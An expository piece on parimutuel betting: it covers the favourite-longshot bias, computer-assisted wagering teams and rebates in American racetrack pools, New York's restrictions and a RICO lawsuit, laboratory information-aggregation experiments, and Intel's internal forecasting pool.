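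The informed bettors then back the favourite until the bet, including the rebate, is no longer profitable. If the track chooses the rebate that earns it the most money, about 13 cents per dollar, the returns before rebates are 87 and 71 cents. Part of the bias survives because the informed bettors still pay some takeout. The gullible bettors lose more than the standard takeout, and since competition leaves the informed bettors with no expected profit, the track collects the difference. Green and colleagues estimate that misleading forecasts raise some tracks' income by as much as 25 per cent.

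The model's predicted returns for bets on the winner differed from the observed returns by an average of 3.8 cents per dollar. The error was 9.2 cents for a model with risk-loving bettors and 7.0 cents for one with bettors who misjudge probabilities. In a separate set of 6,500 races, the odds on favourites shortened in the last half hour and those on longshots lengthened, as the model would predict if informed bettors bet late.

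The correlation between tracks doesn't prove that the forecasts cause the bias. Morning lines are supposed to predict how people will bet, so an oddsmaker whose customers overbet longshots should publish shorter odds on them. But the forecasts still understate the closing odds on longshots, which suggests that they do more than reflect the betting. Green and colleagues also don't claim that tracks mislead people on purpose. Some oddsmakers follow an unwritten rule against quoting odds longer than 30/1, and others say they want to avoid embarrassing errors.

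The bias has shrunk since the 1980s, when the expected returns on horses at 1/1 and 50/1 differed by about 50 cents per dollar bet. The gap is now about 33 cents. Green and colleagues attribute the change to rebates, which spread with online betting and let high-volume bettors profit from smaller errors in the odds.

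## Betting software in American racetrack pools

The biggest rebates in American racing go to professional teams that bet using software. In *computer-assisted wagering* (CAW), a program compares its own estimates of each horse's chances with live pool prices and sends bets at high speed, usually just before the pool closes.

Nobody publishes an exact figure for CAW's share of betting. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2026), lawyers for horseplayers suing several track operators put it at 8 per cent of American racetrack betting in 2003 and about 33 per cent in 2023. Daily Racing Form's *Global Symposium on Racing* (2025) gives 25 to 35 per cent as the usual estimate for the whole market. The share varies between tracks. Hegarty's *NYRA sets date for implementation of further computer-assisted wagering restrictions* (2026) reports 15 to 30 per cent at many major tracks.

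### How the programs bet

A computer-assisted wagering (CAW) team builds a model that estimates each horse's chances. As betting proceeds, its program reads the totals in every pool, works out what each possible bet would pay, and picks those that pay more than the chances justify. If a win bet on a horse pays too little, the program may still find a worthwhile exacta bet that includes it.

The program must also account for how its own bets change the odds, which it can do accurately only if few other bets are still to come. That gives the team a reason to bet late, besides the usual one of hiding what it knows. According to Hegarty, nearly all the teams wait until the horses are entering the starting gate.

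Many details about the teams come from *Public Questions Regarding Computer Assisted Wagering* (2024), a letter from Elite Turf Club to California's racing regulator. Elite is a betting platform for CAW teams. The racetrack company 1/ST Racing, part of the Stronach Group, owns 80 per cent of it, and the New York Racing Association (NYRA) owns the rest. Elite has between 12 and 20 customers at any time and requires each to bet at least $20 million a year. The company that processes their bets can handle up to 2,000 a second from one customer.

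In a sample of win pools at Santa Anita Park in California, computer-assisted wagering (CAW) made up about 17 per cent of the money but 43 per cent of the money that arrived in the last 60 seconds. Ordinary bettors still supplied more than half of the late money.

Odds often change after a race starts, which leads some people to suspect that the teams can bet after everyone else. Elite Turf Club denies this and attributes the changes to processing time. The computers take 3 to 5 seconds to collect the last bets from around the world and another 10 to 12 to calculate the odds. Elite also forbids its customers to cancel bets, so they can't mislead others with a large bet and then withdraw it, as Camerer did in his experiment.

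The horseplayers' lawyers allege that the teams have better access to information. Elite replies that everybody gets the same data feed. But even with the same data, a person with a phone can't compare thousands of combinations in the last few seconds.

### How a rebate makes a losing bet profitable

Suppose takeout is 20 per cent and Comet's price is 0.25, so a winning unit pays 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 3.20. If Comet's real chance is 0.2875, a unit bet on it returns 0.92 on average. An ordinary customer who keeps making this bet loses 8 per cent of the stakes. A team that receives a 13 per cent rebate on its stakes gets back 0.92 + 0.13 = 1.05 per unit, a profit of 5 per cent. The *First Amended Complaint* uses the same percentages to illustrate the teams' advantage.

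In general, a small bet breaks even when

real chance ÷ price = (1 − rebate) ÷ (1 − takeout)

With a 20 per cent takeout, an ordinary customer needs horses whose chances of winning are at least 25 per cent higher than their share of the pool to break even. A team with the 13 per cent rebate needs chances only about 9 per cent higher, and such horses are much easier to find.

The rebate can also determine whether research is worth paying for. A team that bets $20 million a year on these terms makes $1 million, from which it must pay its analysts and programmers. Without the rebate, the same bets would lose $1.6 million.

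This is an argument for rebates if the goal is accurate prices. If Comet's real chance is 0.6, informed bettors without a rebate will stop backing it when its price reaches 0.48, while competing teams with a 13 per cent rebate will continue until it reaches 0.55. This fits Green and colleagues' suggestion that rebates have helped to shrink the favourite-longshot bias.

### Who pays for the teams' winnings

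Elite Turf Club calculated how much CAW costs other bettors in a pool of $100,000. It assumed a 20 per cent takeout, with ordinary bettors staking $80,000 and CAW teams $20,000. If the teams get back 90 cents per dollar before rebates, they collect $18,000. That leaves $62,000 for the ordinary bettors, or 77.5 cents per dollar, so their effective takeout is 22.5 per cent.

Adding a 13 per cent rebate to Elite's figures shows where the money goes:

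| | Staked | Received from the pool | Rebate | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bettors | $80,000 | $62,000 | 0 | −$18,000 |
| CAW teams | $20,000 | $18,000 | $2,600 | +$600 |
| Track and its partners | 0 | $20,000 | −$2,600 | +$17,400 |

If the ordinary bettors had staked the same $80,000 without the teams, they would have lost $16,000. The teams therefore cost them another $2,000. The teams keep only $600 of this, and the other $1,400 goes to the track and its partners, who have a strong reason to welcome CAW as long as the ordinary bettors keep betting. (Some of the money supports racing: about 4 per cent of every CAW dollar bet at Santa Anita and Del Mar goes towards prize money there.)

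The plaintiffs object that the teams' share is now often more than 20 per cent. If the teams supplied a third of the pool and still got back 90 cents per dollar, the effective takeout for everyone else would be 25 per cent. But that return would be hard to keep up, because the more the teams bet, the worse their own odds become.

Elite argues that removing its customers wouldn't necessarily help ordinary bettors, because the pools would be smaller and the next most skilful bettors would win instead. That is plausible, since some people without CAW accounts are also very good at betting. But those people don't get the same rebates, so they would have to pass up many bets that the teams now make.

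### When a large bettor helps or harms the others

In *High-Roller Impact*, Erhan Bayraktar and Alexander Munk examine how one large bettor affects many small ones. In their model, everyone bets at the same time on an event with two possible outcomes, maximises expected profit according to fixed beliefs, and pays the same takeout. Small bettors stake everything on an outcome if they expect to profit at the final price, and otherwise bet nothing.

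Like the large bettors in Ottaviani and Sørensen's example, this one holds back to protect the odds. Suppose the small bettors have staked A on the outcome that the large bettor favours and B on the other. If k is the fraction of the pool paid out and q is the large bettor's probability for the favoured outcome, the best stake brings the total on that outcome up to

√(A × B × kq ÷ (1 − kq))

provided that this is more than A and the large bettor can afford it. Bayraktar and Munk prove that there is exactly one equilibrium as long as takeout is below 50 per cent.

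In their first example, the event has a real chance of 0.9, and the large bettor knows it. The small bettors' beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They have 1 unit of wealth between them, as does the large bettor. With a takeout of 20 per cent, the model gives these results:

| | Without the large bettor | With the large bettor |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the event | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Small bettors' total stakes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
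| Large bettor's stake | 0 | 0.29 |
| Small bettors' expected loss | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Large bettor's expected profit | 0 | 0.08 |
| Operator's takeout | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The small bettors' losses nearly double, but the price moves only slightly towards 0.9. As the price rises, some small bettors stop backing the event and others start to bet against it, attracted by the better odds on the wrong side. Their response cancels much of the large bettor's effect on the price.

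The small bettors gain if the large bettor makes a mistake. In the second example, the event's real chance is 0.47, but the large bettor estimates it at 0.57 and bets on it. With no takeout, the small bettors would gain about 1 per cent of their wealth at the large bettor's expense. With a takeout above about 12 per cent, the large bettor wouldn't bet, because the expected advantage would be too small. A 13 per cent rebate would lead the large bettor to bet even at a takeout of 20 per cent, so rebates can also encourage bets that help the small bettors.

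A large bettor can also give small bettors someone to bet against. In another example, almost all the small bettors think the event is very unlikely, so they have little opposition until a large bettor who thinks it is very likely joins the pool. The small bettors then bet more and expect larger profits, though whether they benefit depends on who is right. The operator collects more takeout.

American racing seems closest to the first example, based on Elite's own figures. Teams that get back 90 cents per dollar bet when the average bettor gets 80 take money from the rest of the pool, even if they lose on some races.

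In the last example, the operator chooses the takeout to maximise its revenue. If all the bettors are small, with half nearly certain of one outcome and half nearly certain of the other, the best takeout for the operator is about 49 per cent, because they will bet even on terrible terms. If one large bettor takes over one side, the best takeout falls to about 16 per cent, because the large bettor won't stake much on worse terms. The remaining small bettors benefit from the lower takeout too. Rebates remove this benefit, because they let a track offer low takeout only to large bettors.

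The model covers a single round in which everyone bets at the same time, so it can't show the effects of betting last. It also leaves out the long-term risk that ordinary bettors will lose too much and stop betting.

### New York's speed limits

In 2021, NYRA became the first American racing organisation to restrict when CAW teams can bet. It barred CAW from its win pools once the countdown to the start reached two minutes. In 2026, it extended the restrictions to its other pools. The terms are in the Association's own announcement, McKenna's *NYRA to implement new guardrails for CAW activity* (2026):

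- From 5 February, CAW must stop when the countdown reaches one minute in all pools that didn't already have a restriction.
- Betting counts as CAW if it exceeds six bets per second.
- The two-minute rule for win pools stays in force.
- The Late Pick 5 and Pick 6, in which people try to name the winners of five or six races in a row, remain closed to CAW.

The countdown changes from two minutes to one when 1 minute 59 seconds remain, and loading the horses into the gate takes more time. Ordinary bettors therefore have about three minutes to bet after the cutoff, according to TrueNicks' *NYRA Seeing Reduced Volatility in Late Odds Changes* (2026).

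Teams can keep placing bets of any size after the cutoff if they slow down to six per second. The limit matters most for bets on combinations. A ten-horse race has 10 possible winners, 90 exactas and 720 trifectas. If each combination requires a separate bet, a team needs two minutes to cover all the trifectas at six bets per second, but less than half a second at 2,000 per second.

The teams must now bet either at full speed before the cutoff, while others can still react, or slowly after it. Either way, they can no longer be sure how much others will bet after them.

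### What happened after the new rule

NYRA worked with a racing security agency to measure how much the odds on each horse changed late in the betting, averaged across the field. In NYRA's exacta pools, this measure fell from 5.95 in January to an average of 2.59 between 11 February and 25 May. On the day before the restrictions began, it exceeded 12 in two races.

CAW's share of betting fell from 20–22 per cent to 12–13 per cent, according to Daily Racing Form's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026). Two of the about 20 CAW players active in NYRA's pools left because of the new rule, and their departure accounted for most of the decline. The others bet somewhat less and moved most of their bets to just before the cutoff, though quite a few kept betting after it at the permitted speed.

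The fall in volatility is large, and it fits the change in when the teams bet. But it comes from comparing one month with the next few at the same tracks, without a control group. It also measures how much the odds moved, not how well they predicted the results. Late bets can make odds more accurate by bringing in new information, so steadier odds could be better or worse forecasts.

The effect on total betting is much harder to judge. Betting in the first quarter of 2026 was down 23.9 per cent, of which the decline in CAW accounted for five percentage points. The rest of the fall came from other bettors, but it's not clear that the rule had anything to do with it:

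- NYRA cancelled nine days of racing because of bad weather.
- Many of the replacement days were weekdays instead of weekends.
- The quarter included January, before the rule began.

NYRA's chief executive, David O'Rourke, acknowledged the restrictions had cost the Association revenue. Ordinary bettors had not replaced the lost CAW money by late May. He saw some signs that larger ordinary bettors were returning, and said their betting had increased in the win pools, where the two-minute rule had been in force for nearly five years. This is weak evidence that the same will happen in the other pools, since many other things could have changed in that time.

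NYRA also risks losing the teams' money to tracks with looser rules. Other tracks have introduced some limits, but mostly in the win pool.

### Other ways to limit the teams' advantage

Del Mar, in California, copied New York's win-pool rule during its 2025 summer season. It announced on 29 July that, from 31 July, computer-assisted wagering (CAW) in the win pool would have to stop two minutes before the start. Three days before the announcement, the horse Nanci Griffith had won after its odds dropped from 18/1 to 6/1 in the last update. A $2 bet on it therefore paid $14, not the $38 implied by the earlier odds.

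TrueNicks' *Del Mar to Close Win Pool to CAW* (2025) quotes figures from the economist and horseplayer Marshall Gramm. About 15 per cent of win-pool money at the meeting arrived in the last update, slightly less than the year before. The odds shortened late on 40 winners and lengthened on 30, so late money often went to losing horses. Bettors are more likely to remember the winners whose odds collapsed than those that paid more than expected.

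Another approach is to charge more for late bets. TTR AusNZ's *Hong Kong's $9 billion investment to target illegal betting* (2026) reports that Winfried Engelbrecht-Bresges, the head of the Hong Kong Jockey Club, sympathised with the purpose of NYRA's rule but had reservations about how blunt it was. The alternative under discussion was to change the takeout on last-minute bets. For example, if a team's rebate fell from 13 to 5 per cent in the last minute, a bet that returned 92 cents per dollar would lose 3 cents instead of making 5. The team could still bet late when its advantage was big enough, but otherwise it would have to bet earlier or stay out.

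A Kentucky bill would go much further. *An Act relating to pari-mutuel wagering* (General Assembly, 2026), as drafted in January, requires equal terms for everyone who places the same type of bet in the same pool. It bans "preferential pricing, rebates, access, information, technology, latency, or other advantages" that are not uniformly available. This would address the difference in price, which New York's speed limit does not. But people could still dispute whether a rebate is "uniformly available" if anyone can get it by betting $20 million a year.

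Gramm wants tracks to lower takeout for everyone, and some horseplayers' groups suggest an average of 12 per cent. If that replaced both the 20 per cent takeout and the rebate in the Comet example, a unit bet at the same price would return 1.15 × 0.88 = 1.01 on average. The ordinary customer's 8 per cent loss would become a 1 per cent profit, and the team's profit would fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Elite Turf Club says its customers would keep betting under such a system, but much less.

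### The racketeering suit

In October 2025, horseplayer Ryan Dickey sued several track operators and betting companies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a federal law originally aimed at the Mafia. By February 2026 the suit had seven plaintiffs seeking to represent everyone in the United States who bet in the affected pools without a computer-assisted wagering (CAW) account. The defendants include the New York Racing Association (NYRA), the Stronach Group and Churchill Downs, each of which owns all or part of a CAW platform.

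The plaintiffs claim that the teams' rebates, speed and access have turned the pools into illegal gambling, and that the odds shown to ordinary customers are false. Dickey says he used to bet about $100 a week and has stopped, and five other plaintiffs say they have cut back. Their accounts illustrate how CAW could drive people away, although people suing the tracks are unlikely to be typical customers.

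The defendants replied in letters to the court, which TDN's *Two Sides Spar in CAW Lawsuit* describes. They argue that the teams use the same data as everybody else and simply analyse it differently. They compare rebates to the free rooms that casinos give regular customers and point out that changing odds are a normal part of pool betting.

In September 2026, the defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs can't show identifiable financial losses. The judge had not ruled by 23 September, when Conneller (2026) reported the request in *Churchill Downs, NYRA Fight ‘Rigged’ Horse Betting Pools RICO Lawsuit*.

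Dickey's lawyers say the betting companies' detailed records make it possible to calculate each person's losses precisely. Someone could remove the teams' bets from the records and work out what the remaining tickets would have paid. But the calculation would show that some ordinary winners gained from CAW, since the teams lost every bet in several of the races that Santa Anita sampled. It would also assume that everyone else would have made the same bets, even though the odds on the board would have been different.

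## Laboratory pools and a forecasting pool inside Intel

Nobody can recover what each bettor at a racetrack knew, so racing data can't show how much of that knowledge reached the odds. In a laboratory, the experimenter gives the bettors their information, and can therefore combine it all by Bayes' rule and see how close the pool price came to the resulting probability.

### Six letters and an urn

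Plott, Wit and Yang (2003), in *Parimutuel betting markets as information aggregation devices*, ran the first experiments of this kind on betting pools. They used a simpler and a more complex setting. In the complex one, people bet on which of six equally likely letters, A to F, was the winner. Each person privately saw three draws from an urn that held five balls of the winning letter and two of each other letter, with the ball going back after each draw. The draws left people with these beliefs:

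| Draws | How common | Probability of each letter |
|---|---|---|
| All the same (AAA) | 5% | A 0.76, each of the others 0.05 |
| Two the same (AAB) | 45% | A 0.49, B 0.20, each of the others 0.08 |
| All different (ABC) | 50% | A, B and C 0.24 each, each of the others 0.10 |

Half the people therefore know very little individually, but a group's combined draws are much more informative. Ten people have 30 draws between them, of which about 10 will show the winning letter and 4 will show each of the others. Each extra draw of one letter multiplies its odds against another by 2.5, so a lead of six draws makes the odds about 244 to 1 in favor of the winning letter over each of the others, which gives it a probability of about 0.98.

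Suppose instead that everyone ignores the odds and backs the letter they drew most often, splitting their money three ways if all their draws differ. In a large group, the price of the winner would be 0.38 and the price of each other letter 0.12. The winner would be the clear favourite but still far underpriced. For its price to rise from 0.38 to 0.98, people have to learn from each other's bets.

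### Whether people learned from the odds

Plott and colleagues found that the betting pooled some information in both settings. In the simpler one, prices best fitted a model in which people bet as if they had worked out everyone else's signals from the odds. In the six-letter setting, models in which people used only their own signals were more accurate. Waiting and bluffing both reduced the information in the prices.

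Prices seemed to pool people's information, even though in the best model everyone ignored everyone else. To solve this puzzle, Kálovcová and Ortmann (2009, *Understanding the Plott-Wit-Yang Paradox*) wanted to look at individual bets, but the original data had been lost, so they repeated the six-letter experiment with 109 students in nine sessions of 16 rounds.

Their explanation is that different behaviour can produce the same prices. Suppose there are only two letters, A and B. Ann's signal favours A, and Ben's favours B equally strongly. If each bets on the letter their own signal favours, both prices are 0.5. The prices are also 0.5 if each notices the other's bets, decides that the signals cancel out and splits their money evenly.

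The individual bets showed that the students did pay attention to the odds. About a third of their money went on letters that they would have ignored if they had relied only on their own draws. Their bets were closer to the odds than to their own signals, and they trusted their signals less when the odds contradicted them. They also followed the odds more in the last eight rounds than in the first eight. (Some of the match was automatic, because the groups averaged 12 people and each person's bets were part of the odds.)

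But this learning barely improved the prices. Both studies measure the distance between two sets of prices in a way that is equivalent to the fraction of the pool that would have to move to turn one set into the other. In Kálovcová and Ortmann's experiment, 49.5 per cent of the money would have had to move, on average, to reach the full-information prices. If all the students had used only their own signals, the figure would have been 51.5 per cent. Prices that matched the beliefs of the best-informed person in each group would have been much closer, at 38 per cent.

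Laboratory results on pooling information have been hard to reproduce in other kinds of market too. Plott and Sunder's 1988 securities-trading experiments are standard evidence that prices can combine what traders know. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues repeated those experiments directly in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* and found weaker support for that conclusion.

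### Making people pay to wait

In pilot sessions for the replication, some students waited until shortly before the close, then bet everything on the favourite. This was profitable. In the main experiment, the favourite's average price was 0.517, but it won 66 per cent of the time, so a unit bet on it at the close returned roughly 1.28 on average. Someone with no signal could have made money by copying the crowd, but someone with a useful signal who did the same would have kept that information out of the price.

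Plott and colleagues closed betting at a random time, which made waiting to bet risky. Kálovcová and Ortmann did the same, and paid students for only four random rounds so that a late bettor couldn't rely on many wins to cover a few losses.

Axelrod, Kulick and colleagues (2007), in *Design Improved Parimutuel-type Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, charged more for later bets instead. They used the same six letters and urn, but betting lasted exactly two minutes, and the price of a ticket rose by one franc (the experiment's currency) every second, from 90 to 210. Every winning ticket paid the same amount, whenever it was bought.

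Under this rule, an early bettor can profit from being copied. Suppose Ann buys one ticket on A at the start for 90 francs, and Ben copies her at the last second, paying 210. If nobody else bets and A wins, they split the 300 francs equally, so Ann gains 60 and Ben loses 60. In an ordinary pool, both would have got their money back.

The rising price also gives people with strong signals the most reason to bet first. If someone has drawn A twice and B once, A has a 49 per cent chance of winning. Tickets cost 2.33 times as much at the last second, so if winning tickets pay about the same in either case, a franc spent on A immediately is worth more than a franc spent at the last second by someone who knows the winner. Someone with three different letters has only a 24 per cent chance of picking the winner at the start, so they should wait if the odds will eventually point them to a letter with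 at least a 56 per cent chance.

These pools differed from a racetrack in other ways as well:

| | Money for betting | Unspent money | Operator | Ticket price | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York racetrack | Bettors' own | Kept | Keeps 16–24% | Constant | Start of the race |
| Plott and colleagues | Supplied | Lost | Adds a bonus | Constant | Random |
| Kálovcová and Ortmann | Supplied | Three-quarters kept | Takes and adds nothing | Constant | Random, after 2–5 minutes |
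| Axelrod and colleagues | Supplied | Kept | Adds a bonus | Rises | Fixed, after 2 minutes |

In most of Axelrod's sessions, each person could spend up to 4,500 francs a round, including a loan, and the operator added a bonus of 9,000 francs to the pool. If ten people spent everything, the bonus raised the payout by a fifth, equivalent to a takeout of minus 20 per cent. The bonus gave people a reason to bet even if they suspected that others knew more. In pilots for the replication, students spent 78 per cent of their money with a bonus and 64 per cent without one.

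Supplying new money each round also meant that good forecasters couldn't gain influence by getting richer, so the price could improve only if people learned. (In two of Axelrod's sessions, people bet their own earlier winnings in the last four rounds, but the analysis leaves those rounds out.)

### Betting twice on the same question

Axelrod and colleagues ran seven sessions with groups of 9 to 19 students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In some rounds, they closed the betting, showed everyone the final odds, and opened a second pool on the same question without naming the winner. The students kept their original signals and could also use what the first pool had revealed.

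This is close to a direct test of Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory that the favourite-longshot bias exists because bettors see the final odds too late to use them.

The next table compares prices with how often the letters won. For the rising-price pools, the "price" is a letter's share of the tickets, because that share determines the payout per ticket.

| Letter's rank in the betting | Constant price (144 rounds): price | Won | Rising price, first pool (90 rounds): price | Won | Rising price, second pool (42 rounds): price | Won |
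|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.52 | 66% | 0.63 | 68% | 0.73 | 71% |
| Second | 0.19 | 13% | 0.17 | 20% | 0.15 | 17% |
| Third | 0.11 | 13% | 0.10 | 9% | 0.07 | 12% |
| Last three together | 0.18 | 8% | 0.10 | 3% | 0.06 | 0% |

The constant-price figures come from the replication by Kálovcová and Ortmann. In the first pools with rising prices, the three least popular letters had 10 per cent of the tickets but won only 3 of 90 rounds. In the second pools, the favourite's price was almost exactly right. Axelrod and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from people betting before the odds have settled and has no psychological basis.

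The shift in the favourite's price supports them, since the same people with the same signals moved it towards the correct value. The evidence on longshots is much weaker. The last three letters still had 6 per cent of the tickets in the second pools and never won. If their real chance had been 6 per cent, they would still have had about a 7 per cent chance of losing all 42 rounds, so the data can't show whether people were still overbetting them. A two-minute game with six letters also can't show that racetrack bettors judge small probabilities well.

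The new rules also raised the favourite's price much more than its winning rate. The favourite won 66 per cent of the time with a constant price and 68 per cent in the first pools with a rising price, but these figures come from different groups of students. Axelrod's own comparison with the 2003 experiment also uses different groups, and it can't separate the effect of the rising price from that of the fixed closing time. The difference in the favourite's winning rate wasn't statistically significant.

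Both rates are far below what the signals allowed. In the 48 rounds that Axelrod and colleagues ran only once, the favourite won 71 per cent of the time, while the letter best supported by all the signals won 98 per cent. The favourite was still right more often than the best guess of the 96 per cent of participants who did not have three identical draws. But a few groups produced a *mirage*, in which the betting strongly favours an outcome that the combined signals don't support.

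### Asking bettors what they believe

Making bettors think about probabilities separately from payouts can also improve the price. Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer tested this in *Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets* (2007), with groups of eight people in Strasbourg betting on two equally likely colours. Each person received a signal that was right three times in four, saw the earlier bets and had to bet one token when their turn came.

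The experiment had three conditions, each with four groups of bettors and 20 rounds. In the first, people only bet. In the second, a separate group watched the bets and forecast the winner. In the third, the bettors themselves gave a new forecast before every bet. A proper scoring rule determined the payment for each forecast, and nobody saw anyone else's forecasts.

| | Bets only | Observers forecast | Bettors forecast |
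|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the available information in the final price | 50% | 53% | 68% |
| Rounds with a clearly underpriced favourite | 88% | 69% | 44% |
| Bets against both one's own signal and the favourite, when possible | 11% | 11% | 3% |
| Bets that wrongly followed the favourite against one's own signal, when possible | 22% | 30% | 34% |

In the first row, a price stuck at 0.5 scores zero, and a price scores 100 per cent if it is what it would have been had each bettor seen all the earlier signals. All four groups of bettors who also made forecasts scored higher than all eight other groups. If the forecasts had made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 495.

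The improvement came mainly from fewer bad bets on longshots. Koessler and colleagues suggest that long odds tempt people who have only a vague idea of the probability, and that having to state a number makes the bet look worse. Stating beliefs also made people more willing to follow the crowd. Following it was usually right, but it sometimes led them to abandon a signal they should have trusted.

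Betting seems to have improved forecasts too. By the end of a round, the average forecast in the observers' groups was 0.30 away from the probability that the signals justified, compared with 0.09 among people who also bet. Some of the gap arose because the observers watched noisier betting. But the bettors still earned 10 per cent more from their forecasts than the observers when the comparison included only identical sequences of bets and signals.

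An operator would have to pay for this improvement. Each bettor made 160 forecasts worth up to €0.15 each, or €24 in total, while their bets returned about €12 on average. The pool was still zero-sum, but bettors could earn most of their money from the forecast payments, which came from outside it. The participants were also better prepared than a typical crowd, because the experimenters used a quiz on the rules to select 128 of the 176 people they recruited.

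### A pool against three alternatives

A pool might work badly with very few people, because there may be nobody willing to take the other side of a bet. Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, compared four methods in groups of just three Caltech students:

- a parimutuel pool
- a *double auction*, in which people post offers to buy and sell, as on a stock exchange
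- a *market scoring rule*, in which people take turns to move a public forecast and an operator pays them for improving it
- an *iterated poll*, in which people report their probabilities five times and see the group average after each round

The poll paid everyone the same amount, based on how accurate the final average was, so a person could earn more only if everyone did.

In the simple setting, the students forecast the flip of a coin that landed heads either 20 or 40 per cent of the time. They didn't know which kind of coin it was, but each privately saw two to four flips of it. In the complex setting, they forecast all eight possible results of flipping three coins. Two of the coins tended to match, and the students didn't know which coin was in which position.

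The errors below are straight-line distances between the group's forecast and the probabilities that all the signals together justified. Each method ran for 32 periods in each setting.

| | Average error, simple | Average error, complex | Periods without a bet or trade, complex | Mirages, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parimutuel pool | 0.295 | 0.605 | 9 of 32 | 7 of 23 |
| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 | 0 | 13 of 32 |
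| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 | 0 | 7 of 32 |
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 0 | 3 of 32 |

In the simple setting, the double auction had the smallest error, but the poll and the pool were so close that chance could explain the differences. In the complex setting, the poll was clearly more accurate than the pool and the double auction. It also had a smaller average error than the market scoring rule, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

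The pool's main weakness was that people often refused to bet, as happened in 4 of the 32 simple periods and 9 of the 32 complex ones. The no-trade theorem predicts such refusals when there is no bonus and nobody bets for fun. The poll and the market scoring rule avoided this problem with a subsidy from the operator of about 26 cents per person per period in the simple setting and 35 cents in the complex one.

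People also had more reason to mislead each other in the pool. Healy and colleagues counted 12 participants in the pool who first moved the forecast away from the full-information answer and later moved it back, compared with 14 in the double auction, 5 under the market scoring rule and 3 in the poll. The poll's averaging also limited the damage one person's odd report could do.

Someone who knew how the coins worked could have calculated a forecast without seeing any flips. In the complex setting, even the winning method, the poll, beat that forecast in only 31 per cent of periods. The pool beat it in about 4 per cent of the periods in which anyone bet, and the double auction never did. The results for each method and setting came from only four groups of three people, so one confused person could affect a quarter of those results.

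Polls had less of an advantage in studies with other designs. Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019) gave people different pieces of the information needed to calculate an asset's value, and found that double auction prices were clearly more accurate than the mean or median of those people's forecasts. In a geopolitical forecasting tournament where more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events (Atanasov, 2017), double auction prices were more accurate than a simple average of poll forecasts. Polls of teams did better than the market when statisticians gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for over- or underconfidence. Neither study tested a betting pool, so the evidence that polls beat pools comes from groups of three.

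### Sales forecasts at Intel

Such methods are useful to companies because information about future sales is often spread among many employees. In *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (2002), Chen and Plott describe markets they ran inside Hewlett-Packard, which forecast sales better than the company's usual methods. In 2007, Jay Hopman of the chipmaker Intel wrote about using forecasting markets to manage the risk of misjudging demand. According to Midas Oracle's *INTEL BUSINESS CASE*, Intel's tool worked differently from a prediction market, although Hopman's article uses that term.

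*A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* (Gillen, Plott and Shum, 2017) reports a long-running test at Intel of a forecasting tool developed from laboratory experiments. The tool used some features of parimutuel betting to turn employees' opinions about future sales into probability distributions. Unlike a racetrack pool, it gave people an incentive to reveal information promptly.

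A company can run a pool without asking employees to risk their own money. Suppose it divides next quarter's possible sales into low, middle and high ranges, and gives ten employees 100 free tickets each. They place 200 tickets on the low range, 500 on the middle and 300 on the high. The pool's forecast is then 20, 50 and 30 per cent. If the company has put up a $1,000 prize and sales fall in the middle range, each ticket on that range pays $2.

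Nobody can lose money in this pool, so employees don't need to enjoy gambling to take part. But the prize is fixed, so they still compete with each other. As in any pool, they may back a range that has too few tickets on it for its chances instead of the one they think most likely. Free tickets also give everyone equal influence, however much they know. If the company issues new ones for each question, past success doesn't increase that influence.

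Gillen and colleagues found that the forecasts from Intel's pool were very accurate, especially at short horizons. An earlier version of the paper, *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation*, reports that the pool was more accurate than Intel's official forecast 59 per cent of the time at short horizons.

That is a modest advantage. If the two methods were equally good, the pool would be more accurate in at least 59 of 100 independent comparisons about 4 per cent of the time, and sales forecasts made close together aren't fully independent. The percentage also doesn't show how much smaller the errors were. Even a clear advantage wouldn't prove that a company could drop its official forecast, because employees who have seen that forecast can use it as a starting point for their bets.

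Still, the Intel test is important evidence that a pool can be useful outside a laboratory. Employees had to forecast something that mattered to their employer, without being given signals of known accuracy. Pools may not work as well at other companies. According to Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, corporate prediction markets have a mixed record, including at Google, which ran the two largest.

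Results from students might not carry over to employees, partly because colleagues often share sources. In the Strasbourg experiment, each signal was an independent draw, and everybody knew that it was right three times in four. Ten agreeing signals would justify odds of about 59,000 to 1. If ten salespeople have heard the same rumour about a large order, and the rumour is right three times in four, the correct odds are only 3 to 1. The bets would look the same in both cases, so employees who learned from them as the students did would become far too confident.

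## Pool rules redesigned to reward honest and early reports

An operator can change how the pool pays to encourage more honest or earlier reports. But *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering* (Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan, 2017) proves that if bettors' beliefs are fixed, no wagering mechanism can have all four of these properties: truthfulness, willing participation by everyone who reports honestly, no losses for the operator, and no remaining side bets that bettors would agree to make.

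### Why the four properties conflict

The last property forces people to bet a lot. Ann gives the event a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.4, so both want to bet more as long as both have money that isn't at risk. The rule must therefore keep raising their bets until at least one of them has staked everything.

Suppose a rule has all four properties, and Ann, who knows what Ben will report, claims a probability just above 0.4. The only price that fits both reports is about 0.4, at which Ann stakes 0.67 against Ben's whole unit. Her real belief is 0.8, so she expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.67. Ben can do the same by claiming a probability just under 0.8, which lets him stake 0.25 against Ann's whole unit. His real belief is 0.4, so he expects to gain 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.50.

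A truthful rule would have to make honesty at least as profitable as these lies, so honest reports would have to earn Ann at least 0.67 and Ben at least 0.50, or at least 1.17 in total. But even if Ann and Ben bet all 2 units they have between them, their expected profits, each calculated from their own belief, add up to only 0.8.

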